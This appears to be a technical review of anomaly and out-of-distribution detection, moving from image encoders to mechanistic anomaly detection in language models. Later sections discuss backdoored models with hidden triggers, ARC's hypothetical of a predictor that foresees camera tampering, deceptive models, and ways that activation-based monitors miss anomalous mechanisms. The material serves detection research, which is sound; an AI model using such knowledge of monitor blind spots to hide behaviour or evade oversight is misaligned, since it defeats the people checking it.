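Benchmarks such as ImageNet cover many kinds of photograph, but industrial and medical detectors usually work with only one kind of image. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training on a single kind makes the loss of information worse. A network that sorts chest X-rays by disease need not represent what distinguishes X-rays from other images, so a detector that uses its features may miss an image that is not an X-ray.

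They state this as a theorem. Divide an input x into domain features x_d, which identify the kind of image, and class features x_y, which determine the label y. Assume that the two are independent in the training data, that all the training data come from one domain, and that the encoding z is a deterministic function of x. Assume also that z is sufficient, meaning that x reveals nothing further about the label once z is known, or I(x; y | z) = 0. Finally, assume that among all sufficient encodings, training finds one that minimises

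I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information and β is a positive weight. The first term penalises information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. The theorem concludes that I(x_d; z) = 0, so the encoding carries no information about the domain features.

The proof in the paper compares encodings that depend on x_y, on x_d, or on both. A shorter argument reaches the same result. Because z is a function of x, I(x; z) equals the entropy H(z). Every sufficient encoding has the same I(z; y), which equals H(y) because the input determines the label. Minimising the objective therefore means minimising H(z), which cannot be less than H(y). The label itself is a sufficient encoding that reaches this minimum. Any other encoding that reaches it has

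H(z | y) = H(z) − I(z; y) = 0,

so it must be a function of the label. The label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, and so I(x_d; z) = 0.

The last assumption is strong. The optimal encoding contains only the label, so it would give every wood screw the same vector. Real features vary within a class, so ordinary training evidently stops well short of this optimum.

A more basic gap between the theorem and detection is that the theorem concerns mutual information on the training data, while a detector's success depends on how the encoder responds to domain features that never occurred in training. Suppose the colour saturation of every X-ray is below 0.1, and the encoder adds max(0, saturation − 0.1) to one of its features. This term is zero for all training images, so the encoding still carries no information about x_d in the sense of the theorem. But a colour photograph would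 shift the encoding and could set off an alarm. The theorem explains why training does not protect such a response, but it doesn't prove that the response will be absent.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to partial loss with Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for anyone who guesses a label from limited information. For two equally common domains, the error rate e satisfies

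H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I,

where I is the information, in bits, that the encoding carries about the domain, and H_b(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If I is 0.1 bits, any detector must misjudge at least about 32% of the images. The inequality requires a mixture of domains, however, so the information in it is not the quantity that the theorem sets to zero. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments do not measure the information directly. A successful detector proves that the encoding contains a certain amount, but a poor one may simply fail to use what is there.

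### How much domain information survives

Yang and colleagues assembled 11 single-domain datasets, including colon pathology slides, satellite images, butterflies and playing cards. They withheld a third of each dataset's classes as in-domain anomalies, and repeated this with five random choices of classes. The out-of-domain inputs came from collections such as handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday photographs.

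The table gives FPR@95 averaged over ten of the datasets. Yang and colleagues describe a wrongly rejected normal input as a false positive, so FPR@95 here is apparently the share of normal inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Li and colleagues use the opposite convention. A random score gets an FPR@95 of 95% under either convention.

| Encoder | Score | New classes in the same domain | Other domains |
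|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2 | KNN | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | KNN | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Highest softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | KNN | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because they use the same small version of DINOv2 and the same kind of score. Training the model further on the classes of one domain raised the error on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4%, as expected from the theory. It also made new classes within the domain easier to detect.

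The collapse is far from complete, though. With all three scores, the fine-tuned ResNet did better on other domains than on new classes within its own. Its results varied widely between test sets. With colon slides as the normal data, the highest softmax probability had an FPR@95 of 3.3% for chest X-rays, 38.2% for handwritten digits and 96.1% for textures. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for digits, but this is the average over all eight out-of-domain datasets.) The drop from 38.9% to 16.2% between two scores on the same network means that some information that seemed lost was still in the features.

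Yang and colleagues conclude from the 79.7% in the first row that frozen features lack the detail needed to recognise new classes in a narrow domain. They may be right, but they tested the frozen features only with a KNN distance and did not train an oracle on them. Rippel and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance did much better than a plain distance on the frozen features they used for factory inspection, so the frozen DINOv2 features might also contain class differences that a plain distance misses.

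### Filtering with a second encoder

Since frozen and fine-tuned features have opposite weaknesses, Yang and colleagues use both in sequence. Their domain filter computes the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest training image in the frozen DINOv2 features. It rejects the image if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances among training images. An ordinary detector on the fine-tuned features then scores the images that pass. Averaging the two scores would be simpler, but it would dilute each encoder's score on the anomalies that encoder handles better.

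With KNN as the second detector on the fine-tuned ResNet, the filter reduced the FPR@95 on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left it almost unchanged for new classes, at 64.3%. With the Mahalanobis distance as the second detector, the reduction was smaller, from 16.2% to 11.8%, and the reason is unclear. The filter also worked between two medical domains that DINOv2 had probably seen little of. With colon slides as the normal data and chest X-rays as the anomalies, it lowered the FPR@95 of ReAct, a detector that limits unusually large activations, from 41.0% to 0.4%.

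The filter is less effective when the normal data is more varied than the engineer believes. Yang and colleagues left a dataset of rocks out of the averages because it contained outliers, including a photograph of a marble countertop. These outliers raised the rejection threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon slides, and the FPR@95 on other domains with KNN was still 52.5% after filtering. Moving the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced the FPR@95 to 27.9%, but rejected about 2% of normal images instead of 1%.

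In a screw factory, such a filter should catch a photograph of a glove or an empty conveyor belt. It is much less likely to catch a damaged thread, because a damaged screw comes from the same domain as a sound one. The second detector would have to catch the damage, and in these experiments it still flagged more than half of the normal images to catch 95% of the new classes.

### Why one distance suits some encoders and not others

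The Mahalanobis distance can work very well on one network and badly on another, even with the same normal data. These are Yang and colleagues' FPR@95 figures for inputs from other domains, without the filter. The last network was trained from scratch with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart.

| Normal data | Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned DINOv2 | Contrastive ResNet-50 |
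|---|---|---|---|
| Colon slides | 12.5% | 0.3% | 57.1% |
| Butterflies | 6.7% | 36.7% | 23.8% |

No network is best for both datasets. The poor result of 57.1% is at least partly due to the choice of distance, because KNN on the same features reached 21.8%.

One cause of such differences is that the Mahalanobis distance magnifies directions in which normal inputs hardly vary. This helps only if anomalies differ from normal inputs in those directions. Suppose an encoding has 20 independent directions with a variance of 10 and 1,000 with a variance of 0.1. The table gives approximate AUROCs for two anomalies, with the plain squared distance from the mean for comparison:

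| Anomaly | Plain distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Squared shift of 150 in the 20 high-variance directions | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Squared shift of 10 in the 1,000 low-variance directions | 0.54 | 0.93 |

The Mahalanobis distance makes the first anomaly hard to detect because it divides a large shift by 10 and adds the scaled-up noise of 1,000 irrelevant directions. The second anomaly is hard to detect with the plain distance because its shift, though highly unusual, is small compared with the ordinary variation in the other 20 directions.

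Using the full covariance helped Rippel and colleagues detect factory defects, which showed mostly in low-variance components, but it made Li and colleagues worse at detecting ImageNet-OOD images with ResNet-50. A plausible explanation is that new kinds of object differ from the known classes in the same high-variance directions in which those classes differ from each other. Neither study tested this directly.

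The differences that matter also depend on what the user wants to detect. Li and colleagues give the example of a collection of 1,000 dog breeds and ten cat breeds. A model of how common each breed is would typically score a dog as about 100 times more anomalous than a cat, because each dog breed is rarer. This distinction is useless if the user only wants to find animals other than dogs and cats.

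### Missing familiar features and unfamiliar ones

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, according to which detectors built on learned features recognise a new kind of object because familiar features are weak or missing, not because they respond to the new features. Consistent with this, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, cite evidence that images of new classes usually produce much smaller activations in a network's last layer than images of the training classes do.

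The hypothesis predicts that a detector will miss a spider on an undamaged screw if the spider covers little of the screw and no feature responds to spiders. The familiar features of the screw are all present, so they respond as usual. The encoding is therefore the same as that of a normal screw, which makes the spider a discarded anomaly.

Activation size gives mixed evidence about whether an object is unknown. Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that some researchers have found larger feature vectors for unknown objects and others have found smaller ones, and that the pattern varies from class to class within a network. A detector that relies only on weak activations would therefore be unreliable.

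To detect unfamiliar content, Sivaprasad and Fritz add a term that goes back to the input:

A(x) = F(x) + w·G(x).

F is an ordinary familiarity score, the sum of the distances from the encoding to its two nearest normal encodings. G measures how much of the input the encoder leaves unexplained, and w balances the two.

The second term relies on B-cos networks, in which a unit responds strongly only if its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For any given image, such a network acts as a single linear map, so one can summarise its whole computation by a vector θ(x) with one weight for each input value. The novelty term is

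G(x) = 1 − cos(θ(x), x),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose an encoder uses only the first of two coordinates, so that θ points along (1, 0). The inputs (3, 1) and (3, 4) then have the same encoding, but G is about 0.05 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Like a reconstruction error, G can therefore reveal an anomaly that the encoding discards.

Across eight benchmarks, the combined score had a higher average AUROC than the best earlier method in the comparison, which averaged 0.939. The paper gives the combined score's average as 0.953, but the individual results it reports average 0.946. The gain was clearer where anomalies closely resembled normal data. With dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomaly, the novelty term raised performance from 0.78 to 0.91, though it made no difference with trucks and pickup trucks.

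Sivaprasad and Fritz also report about 40% fewer missed anomalies on three benchmarks. This figure is hard to interpret because they call the errors false negatives in some places and false positives in others, and they chose the thresholds with knowledge of the test labels.

The method also needs some idea of the anomaly in advance. For defects in the pixels, G compares the explanation with the image itself. For unusual objects, Sivaprasad and Fritz apply G to the features of a later layer, where it cannot detect anything that earlier layers have discarded. On the factory photographs of MVTec AD, the combined score reached 0.893, well below the 0.991 of PatchCore, which has no novelty term and compares the features of small image patches with those of normal patches. Its features are local, so a small defect can replace the familiar features in its own patch while barely affecting those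 of the whole image.

### Features that the last layer suppresses

Rabinowitz and colleagues trace the familiarity effect in output-based scores to the last layer of the classifier. A class's logit is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight for that class, plus a constant. Most classes have many weights close to zero, because features useful for other classes would only interfere. An unknown object can therefore produce strange values in the features with near-zero weights without lowering the logit. In one example, 40 normal images of an ImageNet class had an average logit of 8.96, and the 40 unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to that class averaged 8.14.

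The COSTARR score combines the features before and after this weighting. Let F be the feature vector and W_j the weights of the predicted class j. The method multiplies F and W_j coordinate by coordinate, appends the result to F, and takes the cosine between this longer vector and the mean of such vectors over correctly classified training images of class j. It then rescales the cosine to between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the highest logit, also rescaled. A low score indicates an unknown object. In the example, the score averaged 0.647 for the normal images and 0.369 for the unknown ones, a much wider gap.

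Writing out the cosine shows what the combination does. If m is the mean feature vector of class j, its numerator is

Σᵢ (1 + W²ᵢⱼ) Fᵢ mᵢ,

and the two lengths in the denominator have the same factors. COSTARR therefore compares F with the class mean after giving each feature the weight 1 + W²ᵢⱼ. A feature that the last layer ignores still gets a weight of 1, while features important to the class count for somewhat more. This is a remedy for outweighed anomalies. It cannot recover anything that the network lost before computing F.

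The tests used ImageNet as the normal data. Rabinowitz and colleagues report results on NINCO, a set of unknown objects chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet. They measured the area under a curve that plots the share of normal images accepted and correctly classified against the share of unknown images accepted. With ResNet-50, COSTARR scored 0.699, compared with 0.664 for the highest softmax probability and 0.624 for PostMax, the previous leading method. With Hiera-H, a recent transformer, COSTARR scored 0.812, compared with 0.760 for the highest softmax probability and 0.784 for PostMax.

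Most of the improvement over PostMax came from comparing the unweighted features with class means. Using F alone gave 0.681 with ResNet-50 and 0.809 with Hiera-H, while using only the weighted features gave 0.365 and 0.807. Both simplified versions also choose the class by similarity rather than by logit, so some of the drop for ResNet-50 may come from misclassified normal images. On Hiera-H, the difference between F alone and the full score is small, as expected if most weights are well below 1, because the factor 1 + W²ᵢⱼ is then close to 1 for nearly every feature.

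COSTARR requires no retraining and adds little computation, so it is easy to try on an existing classifier. Choosing the threshold is harder. Rabinowitz and colleagues used 10,000 images of unknown objects to help set it when they tested accuracy at a fixed threshold, but a factory with only photographs of sound screws has no such images.

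## Scoring with the internal activations of language models

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of the network, each token has a vector of activations, with 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. These vectors are encodings, so an engineer can measure how far a new text's vectors lie from those of ordinary texts, as with image features. But the engineer often has a harder goal than finding unusual texts, such as detecting whether the model produced a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way.

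### Ordinary outputs for unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named this problem mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates it with a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. In a new case, the model predicts that the diamond will appear because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted images can be identical, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by looking at them. ARC proposes to find an explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted examples, then check whether it also explains the new prediction.

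Detecting abnormal processing differs from detecting OOD inputs, because a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary input abnormally. It can also cause a new kind of false alarm. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a plan that stops a thief keeps the diamond safe for an unusual reason, and the detector may give it as high an anomaly score as tampering. ARC suggests using several sensors to distinguish the two cases, since the readings of a camera and a pressure plate both depend on the diamond if it is really there.

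ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation, and most experiments use a simpler substitute. They look for outliers in the activations, on the assumption that a different reason leaves a different pattern there.

### What the scored vector leaves out

A language model's activations together preserve all the information in its input, because the activations at the input layer identify every token. But a detector scores only some of the activations, or a summary of them, which can leave out the information needed to detect an anomaly.

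The choice of layer and token matters because the last token's activations contain information about an earlier word only after some layer has moved it there. The last layer needs to keep only what determines the next token. If a model answers "True" for two different reasons, the last-token vectors may differ in the middle layers but be the same in the last layer.

Averaging activations over tokens can hide an anomaly that affects only a few tokens. Suppose a text has 200 tokens whose activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and one token is off by 10. The average shifts by 10/200 = 0.05, which is only about 0.7 of its standard deviation of 1/√200 ≈ 0.07.

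A Gaussian summary keeps only the mean and the covariance. Suppose three features each take the value +1 or −1, and in normal data their product is always +1, with the four possible combinations equally common. The features have mean 0 and no two are correlated, so every combination has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3, including the anomalous ones whose product is −1. The distance to the nearest normal point would detect these anomalies, since it is 2 for them and 0 for normal inputs.

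The engineer also cannot invert the covariance matrix when there are fewer trusted examples than dimensions. One remedy is to drop every direction in which the trusted examples do not vary, but this removes any anomaly that appears only in those directions.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the activations with a much longer vector in which only a few entries are nonzero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from these entries. Researchers use such autoencoders because the entries are often easier to interpret than raw activations. The decoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly, so the encoding still loses some information. The autoencoder may have no entry for unusual model behaviour that was absent from its training data, and this behaviour may then show only in the reconstruction error.

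### Experiments with "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions in two known ways. Each prompt contains a name. The model learns to answer correctly when the name is in an "Alice-like" group and to follow a faulty rule when it is in a "Bob-like" group. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so the model counts 12 + 14 = 36 as true. In other tasks, Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a normal output can have an abnormal cause.

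They fine-tuned the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B separately on each task. The trusted data were prompts with four of the Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test data were prompts with twelve other names from each group and questions from the hardest quarter, and those with Bob-like names counted as anomalies. An earlier version had only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Using more names made detection harder on most tasks.

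Some detectors measured the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor (LOF) of the activations. Others used attribution features, which estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, gave its average output. If o is the head's output, ō its average and S the preference, the estimate is

ΔS ≈ (ō − o)ᵀ ∂S/∂o.

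These detectors learned only from trusted data. Another score, quantum entropy, also used the unlabelled test data. It rescales the activations so that trusted data vary equally in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction where the test data vary most. The table gives AUROCs for scores combined across all layers.

| Task | Mistral, LOF on activations | Mistral, LOF on attribution | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, LOF on activations | Llama, LOF on attribution | Llama, quantum entropy |
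|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 1.000 |
| Population of cities | 0.987 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.479 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.846 | 0.853 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.622 |
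| Language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.571 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.659 | 0.789 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.410 | 0.386 |

No detector worked on every task for both models. Nearly all of them did well on arithmetic, but Llama's anomalies on the other tasks were mostly close to undetectable. The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob agree as on those where they disagree, so they were not simply detecting wrong answers.

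Some of the failures occurred because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere, language inference and science questions, so there was no abnormal behaviour to detect. The science questions were also flawed, because over 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". But Llama did learn both ways of answering on the population and sentiment questions, and most detectors still did badly. The population questions had a similar flaw in their answers, but the detectors still worked on them with Mistral.

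A detector can achieve a high AUROC without finding an unusual mechanism. On modular addition, Mistral's behaviour changed little between the two groups of names, yet Johnston and colleagues report near-perfect detection. The detectors may have been responding to the names themselves.

### Why better encodings did not help

In a progress update, EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, also compared the full Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations with a version restricted to the top principal components. The restriction lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.754 on the hemisphere task but raised it from 0.568 to 0.673 on language inference. As with image features, the directions useful for detection depend on the anomaly.

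In a later update, EleutherAI tried two learned transformations of Llama's activations. The first was a normalising flow trained on the activations of the original model. A flow is invertible, so it cannot have discarded the information that distinguishes anomalies. Scoring inputs by the density of the flow's output under its target distribution worked poorly, perhaps because fine-tuning or the prompts had shifted the activations. On each task, the Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results on the flow's output as on the raw activations.

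The second was a sparse autoencoder, also trained on the original model. One score was a Mahalanobis distance that ignored correlations between entries, and the other counted the active entries that had never been active on trusted data. Both performed much like the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of the raw distance had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the counting score and 0.60 with those of LOF on attribution features. Changing how a detector represents the activations thus made less difference than measuring their effect on the output, although simply combining activation and attribution features did not improve detection.

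EleutherAI called the results discouraging, because Llama was "still unambiguously quirky" where detection failed, and gave the work a lower priority.

### Missing information or a poor score

The failures could mean that the scored activations lack the information, that normal variation outweighs it, or that the score assumes the wrong shape for the normal data. EleutherAI and Johnston and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the separation between the two groups of prompts,

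S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ),

where μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts and tr(Σ) is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01 in Johnston and colleagues' plot of the Mahalanobis detector, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

However, the information can be present even when S is small. Suppose the activations have 4,096 independent directions with a total variance of 100, and a Bob-like name shifts them by 0.5 in a direction where their standard deviation is 0.1. Then S is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. A linear classifier using that direction has an AUROC of 0.9998, because the shift is five standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of only about 0.58, because the shift adds 25 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is about 90. The detectors had a similar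 AUROC on Llama's difficult tasks.

The example also suggests how quantum entropy can succeed where other scores fail. If half the test inputs are anomalies, the shift raises the rescaled variance in that direction from 1 to 1 + 25/4 = 7.25. With enough test data, this direction stands out even without labels.

Something like this probably happened with Mistral on sentiment. LOF on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.658 and quantum entropy reached 0.975, so the activations contained the relevant information. Rearranging the earlier bound on AUROC gives T ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)), so the total variation distance between the two groups' activations was at least about 0.78, ignoring sampling error. On language inference, quantum entropy reached 0.814 on Mistral's activations and attribution features did better, so the poor result for LOF on activations doesn't prove that information was lost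 there either.

For Llama on population, every score was near chance, and the cause is unknown. An oracle test could narrow it down, provided that the test prompts used new questions and new names, so that the classifier could not rely on memorised names. If a flexible oracle failed, the researcher could try other layers and tokens. If it succeeded, the researcher could compute the Mahalanobis distance using only the directions that the classifier relies on. If this restricted distance detected the anomalies well, that would mean other directions had outweighed the anomaly. If it still failed but a nearest-neighbour score on the same directions worked, the problem would be the Gaussian summary.

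The test should include the tasks on which Llama did not become quirky. If the oracle also succeeds on those, it is detecting which group a name belongs to, whether or not the model uses that information to choose an answer.

### Influence functions instead of distances

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (ICML 2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani measure how far trusted examples account for a model's output. They use influence functions, which estimate how strongly a model's behaviour on one input is tied to its behaviour on another through shared weights. They chose this approach partly because an adversary can deliberately weaken activation-based detectors.

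The method first records the model's output for each trusted and test input. It then makes a long series of small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to their trained values and favouring weights that still work well on a separate set of trusted data. After each change it computes the loss ℓ on every input, which measures how improbable the originally recorded output has become. An input's score is its average correlation with the trusted examples zᵢ across all the changes,

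s(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ)),

and a low value indicates an anomaly.

For small weight changes, the covariance between the losses on x and z is approximately ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ C ∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the weights and C is the covariance of the weight changes. For example, suppose a model has two weights that change independently with equal variance, and the loss on trusted examples depends only on the first weight, with gradient (1, 0). The loss on an anomaly with gradient (0, 1) has a correlation of 0 with the loss on trusted examples, so the anomaly is easy to detect. The correlation is about 0.71 for an anomaly with gradient (1, 1), and 1 for an anomaly with gradient (1, 0), which goes undetected.

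The method is therefore still subject to the limit on encodings. Its encoding is the list of losses, which has 1,000 numbers in the language-model experiments. An anomaly looks normal if its losses rise and fall like those of trusted examples. The method probably misses different anomalies than a distance measured in the activations does.

Keenan and colleagues argue that anomalous mechanisms tend to use weights that trusted behaviour hardly depends on, because a mechanism that disturbed normal behaviour would be noticed. This is plausible for a backdoor, a hidden response that someone trains into a model to be set off by a trigger in the input. In a small image classifier, they confirmed that gradients for backdoored images spread much further into these little-used directions in weight space than gradients for clean images. The argument is less clearly plausible for mechanisms that arise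 without an attacker, since ARC's own account of a model that turns deceptive after training assumes that honest and deceptive answers involve the same parts of the model.

The main language-model tests used backdoors that make the model reply with a fixed hostile sentence. When the trigger was a marker in the prompt, the method reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the fully trained Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, compared with 0.943 for the Mahalanobis distance. When the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, the method reached 0.982, compared with 0.554 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.761 for the best activation-based detector.

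These results are weaker evidence about ARC's problem than they appear to be. The evaluation kept only anomalies that produced the hostile sentence and normal inputs that did not, so searching the replies for that sentence would have given an AUROC of 1. The method also computes its losses on the model's replies, which differ between the two groups.

A test on quirky arithmetic comes closer, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". Detection was perfect, but the version of the method used needs all the test inputs at once. The test also used one name per character and had no shift from easy to hard questions. Activation-based detectors already do well on arithmetic, and Keenan and colleagues did not try the population and sentiment tasks on which Llama's anomalies went undetected.

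The method is not better for every kind of anomaly either. On a standard benchmark with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and fairly similar images as OOD inputs, the version that scores inputs one at a time reached an AUROC of 0.865, while a nearest-neighbour distance in the features reached 0.906.

It is also much slower than activation-based detectors. On one H100, a data-centre processor, it took about 12 seconds per input with Gemma 2-2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for those detectors, and about 26 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B. In an image experiment, 250 weight changes worked nearly as well as the full number, so a faster version may be possible. The engineer also needs examples on which the model is known to reason normally, and a correct answer doesn't show that it did.

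## Choosing, combining and testing detectors

With normal data alone, an engineer can measure how often a detector raises false alarms, but not how many anomalies it misses. Measuring that takes examples of anomalies. Because a good average can hide a kind of defect that the detector never finds, the following procedure tests one aspect of the input at a time:

1. List the aspects in which an anomaly would matter.
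2. Collect or make examples that change one aspect at a time.
3. Train classifiers to recognise these examples, once from the encoding and once from the raw input.
4. Run the actual anomaly score on the same examples.
5. Search for further anomalies that the score ranks as normal.

### Listing aspects and making examples

For screws, the list might include thread damage, rust, a bent shaft, the wrong type of screw and a foreign object in the frame. It should also include changes the detector should ignore, such as a new lamp.

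Some anomalies in a project can be much harder to detect than others. Dietterich (2021), in *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection*, describes a system that identifies 54 classes of freshwater insects to assess the health of streams. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and field samples also contain leaves, small rocks and rubbish. A detector could flag every leaf and still miss an insect from outside the 54 classes that resembles one of them, so debris and unfamiliar insects need separate tests.

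The most informative examples are pairs that differ only in the defect. For instance, an engineer can photograph an undamaged screw, file down its thread, and photograph it again in the same position under the same lamp. If all the damaged screws were photographed on another day, a classifier could identify them by the lighting. Both photographs of a screw should go into the same set, training or test, so that the classifier isn't tested on a screw it saw in training.

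If making real defects is too expensive, an image-editing model can add artificial ones. In *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) generate defects at four levels of severity, then restore the original pixels wherever the model made no meaningful change. They also generate defect-free images as a control. In a test on turbine parts, the detectors separated generated from real defect-free images with an AUROC of only 0.583, so they were mostly not reacting to traces of the editing.

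Mild defects are the most useful for comparing detectors, since almost any detector finds the severe ones. Pröll and colleagues chose a detector configuration for each category of MVTec AD and measured the regret, the gap in AUROC on real defects between the chosen configuration and the best available one. The best single configuration for all categories had a mean regret of 0.029, even though it was chosen using the real test data. Choosing by the mildest synthetic defects reduced the regret to 0.016, while each of the three more severe levels gave 0.024 or 0.025. The method did not improve the choice of detectors for locating defects within an image.

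### The oracle test

The engineer freezes the encoder, encodes the labelled examples, trains a classifier on some of the encodings and measures its AUROC on the rest. The normal examples should be new to the encoder, because a network may encode its training images differently from other normal images. The engineer also trains a second classifier on the raw inputs with the same labels, then runs the actual detector on the same test examples.

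| Separable from the raw input? | Separable from the encoding? | Detected by the actual score? | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The detector works for this aspect | Test milder examples |
| Yes | Yes | No | The score makes poor use of the encoding | Change the score |
| Yes | No | No | The encoder has lost the information | Change the encoder, or add a score that uses the input again |
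| Yes | No | Yes | The score also uses the input, or the oracle is too weak | Try a stronger oracle |
| No | No | No | The input lacks the information, or both classifiers are too weak | Improve the measurement or collect more examples |

Small tests can be misleading. With 50 normal and 50 anomalous test images, an encoding that contains no information about the defect gives an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests.

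Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, applied this kind of test to image classifiers. The networks learned six classes of CIFAR-10, with the other four as anomalies, or 80 classes of the similar collection CIFAR-100, with the other 20 as anomalies. The actual score flagged images whose highest logit was low. The oracle was a random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees. To estimate what the same architecture could extract from the raw images, Garrepalli also trained it on all the classes and ran the oracle on the resulting encodings. The table gives AUROCs:

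| Data | Encoder trained for | Highest logit | Oracle on the encoding | Oracle, encoder trained on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classification | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classification and reconstruction | 0.787 | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classification | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.809 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classification and reconstruction | 0.724 | 0.825 | 0.845 |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, a better score could improve detection by up to 0.129 on the existing encoding, and a better encoder could add another 0.082. Training the encoder to also reconstruct the image preserved much more of the relevant information, but detection using the highest logit hardly improved. An engineer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the new encoder was barely better.

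The choice of score made an even larger difference on the ordinary classifier. On the encoding where the oracle reached 0.905, an isolation forest reached 0.593 and the local outlier factor reached 0.443, which is worse than chance.

Some of these ceilings are probably too high. Garrepalli describes training the all-class network on all the data, apparently including the test images, which would inflate the last column. Dietterich, who presented the same project, warns that the weight on reconstruction was tuned with labelled test data. A detector trained on normal data alone may not be able to reach even a correct ceiling.

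### Weak oracles and invented anomalies

A low oracle score can be due to the oracle rather than the encoding. Garrepalli also tried an oracle that had to name an image's known class or declare the image unknown, instead of only separating known from unknown. On the CIFAR-10 encoder with reconstruction, this lowered the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.851, which shrank the apparent room for improvement from 0.196 to 0.064. On CIFAR-100, however, the oracle that named classes did slightly better than the simpler one.

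Dietterich adds that linear models cannot easily use the information in these encodings, which is another reason to treat the linear oracle of Li and colleagues as a lower bound on what the features contain. An engineer should try at least one linear and one flexible oracle, choose between them on validation data, and attribute failure to the encoder only if both fail with plenty of examples.

A detector can recognise synthetic anomalies perfectly and still miss real ones. Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, studied reusable containers that show wear even when they are sound. They pasted textures onto images of sound containers in patches shaped by random noise, and trained a linear classifier on frozen features to detect these synthetic defects. On real defects, the classifier had an AUROC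 of 0.70. Adding 10% of the real training defects to its training data raised this to 0.88, so the features contained useful information that the classifier had not learned to use from the synthetic defects alone.

To see why, Wahyudi and colleagues compared the average change that synthetic defects make in the features, d_syn, with the average change that real defects make, d_real. The angle between the two is

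θ = arccos(d_syn · d_real / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖)).

An angle of 0° means that real and synthetic defects shift the features in the same direction, and 90° means that the shifts are unrelated. For the containers, the angle was 73°, while the angle between two halves of the real defects was only 23°. For the textures in MVTec AD, the angle between real and synthetic defects was 42°, and a classifier trained only on synthetic defects reached 0.995. Success on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the same synthetic defects will work in another factory.

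*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) similarly found that validation results on known and synthetic anomalies were usually perfect, but results on unknown anomalies could be low.

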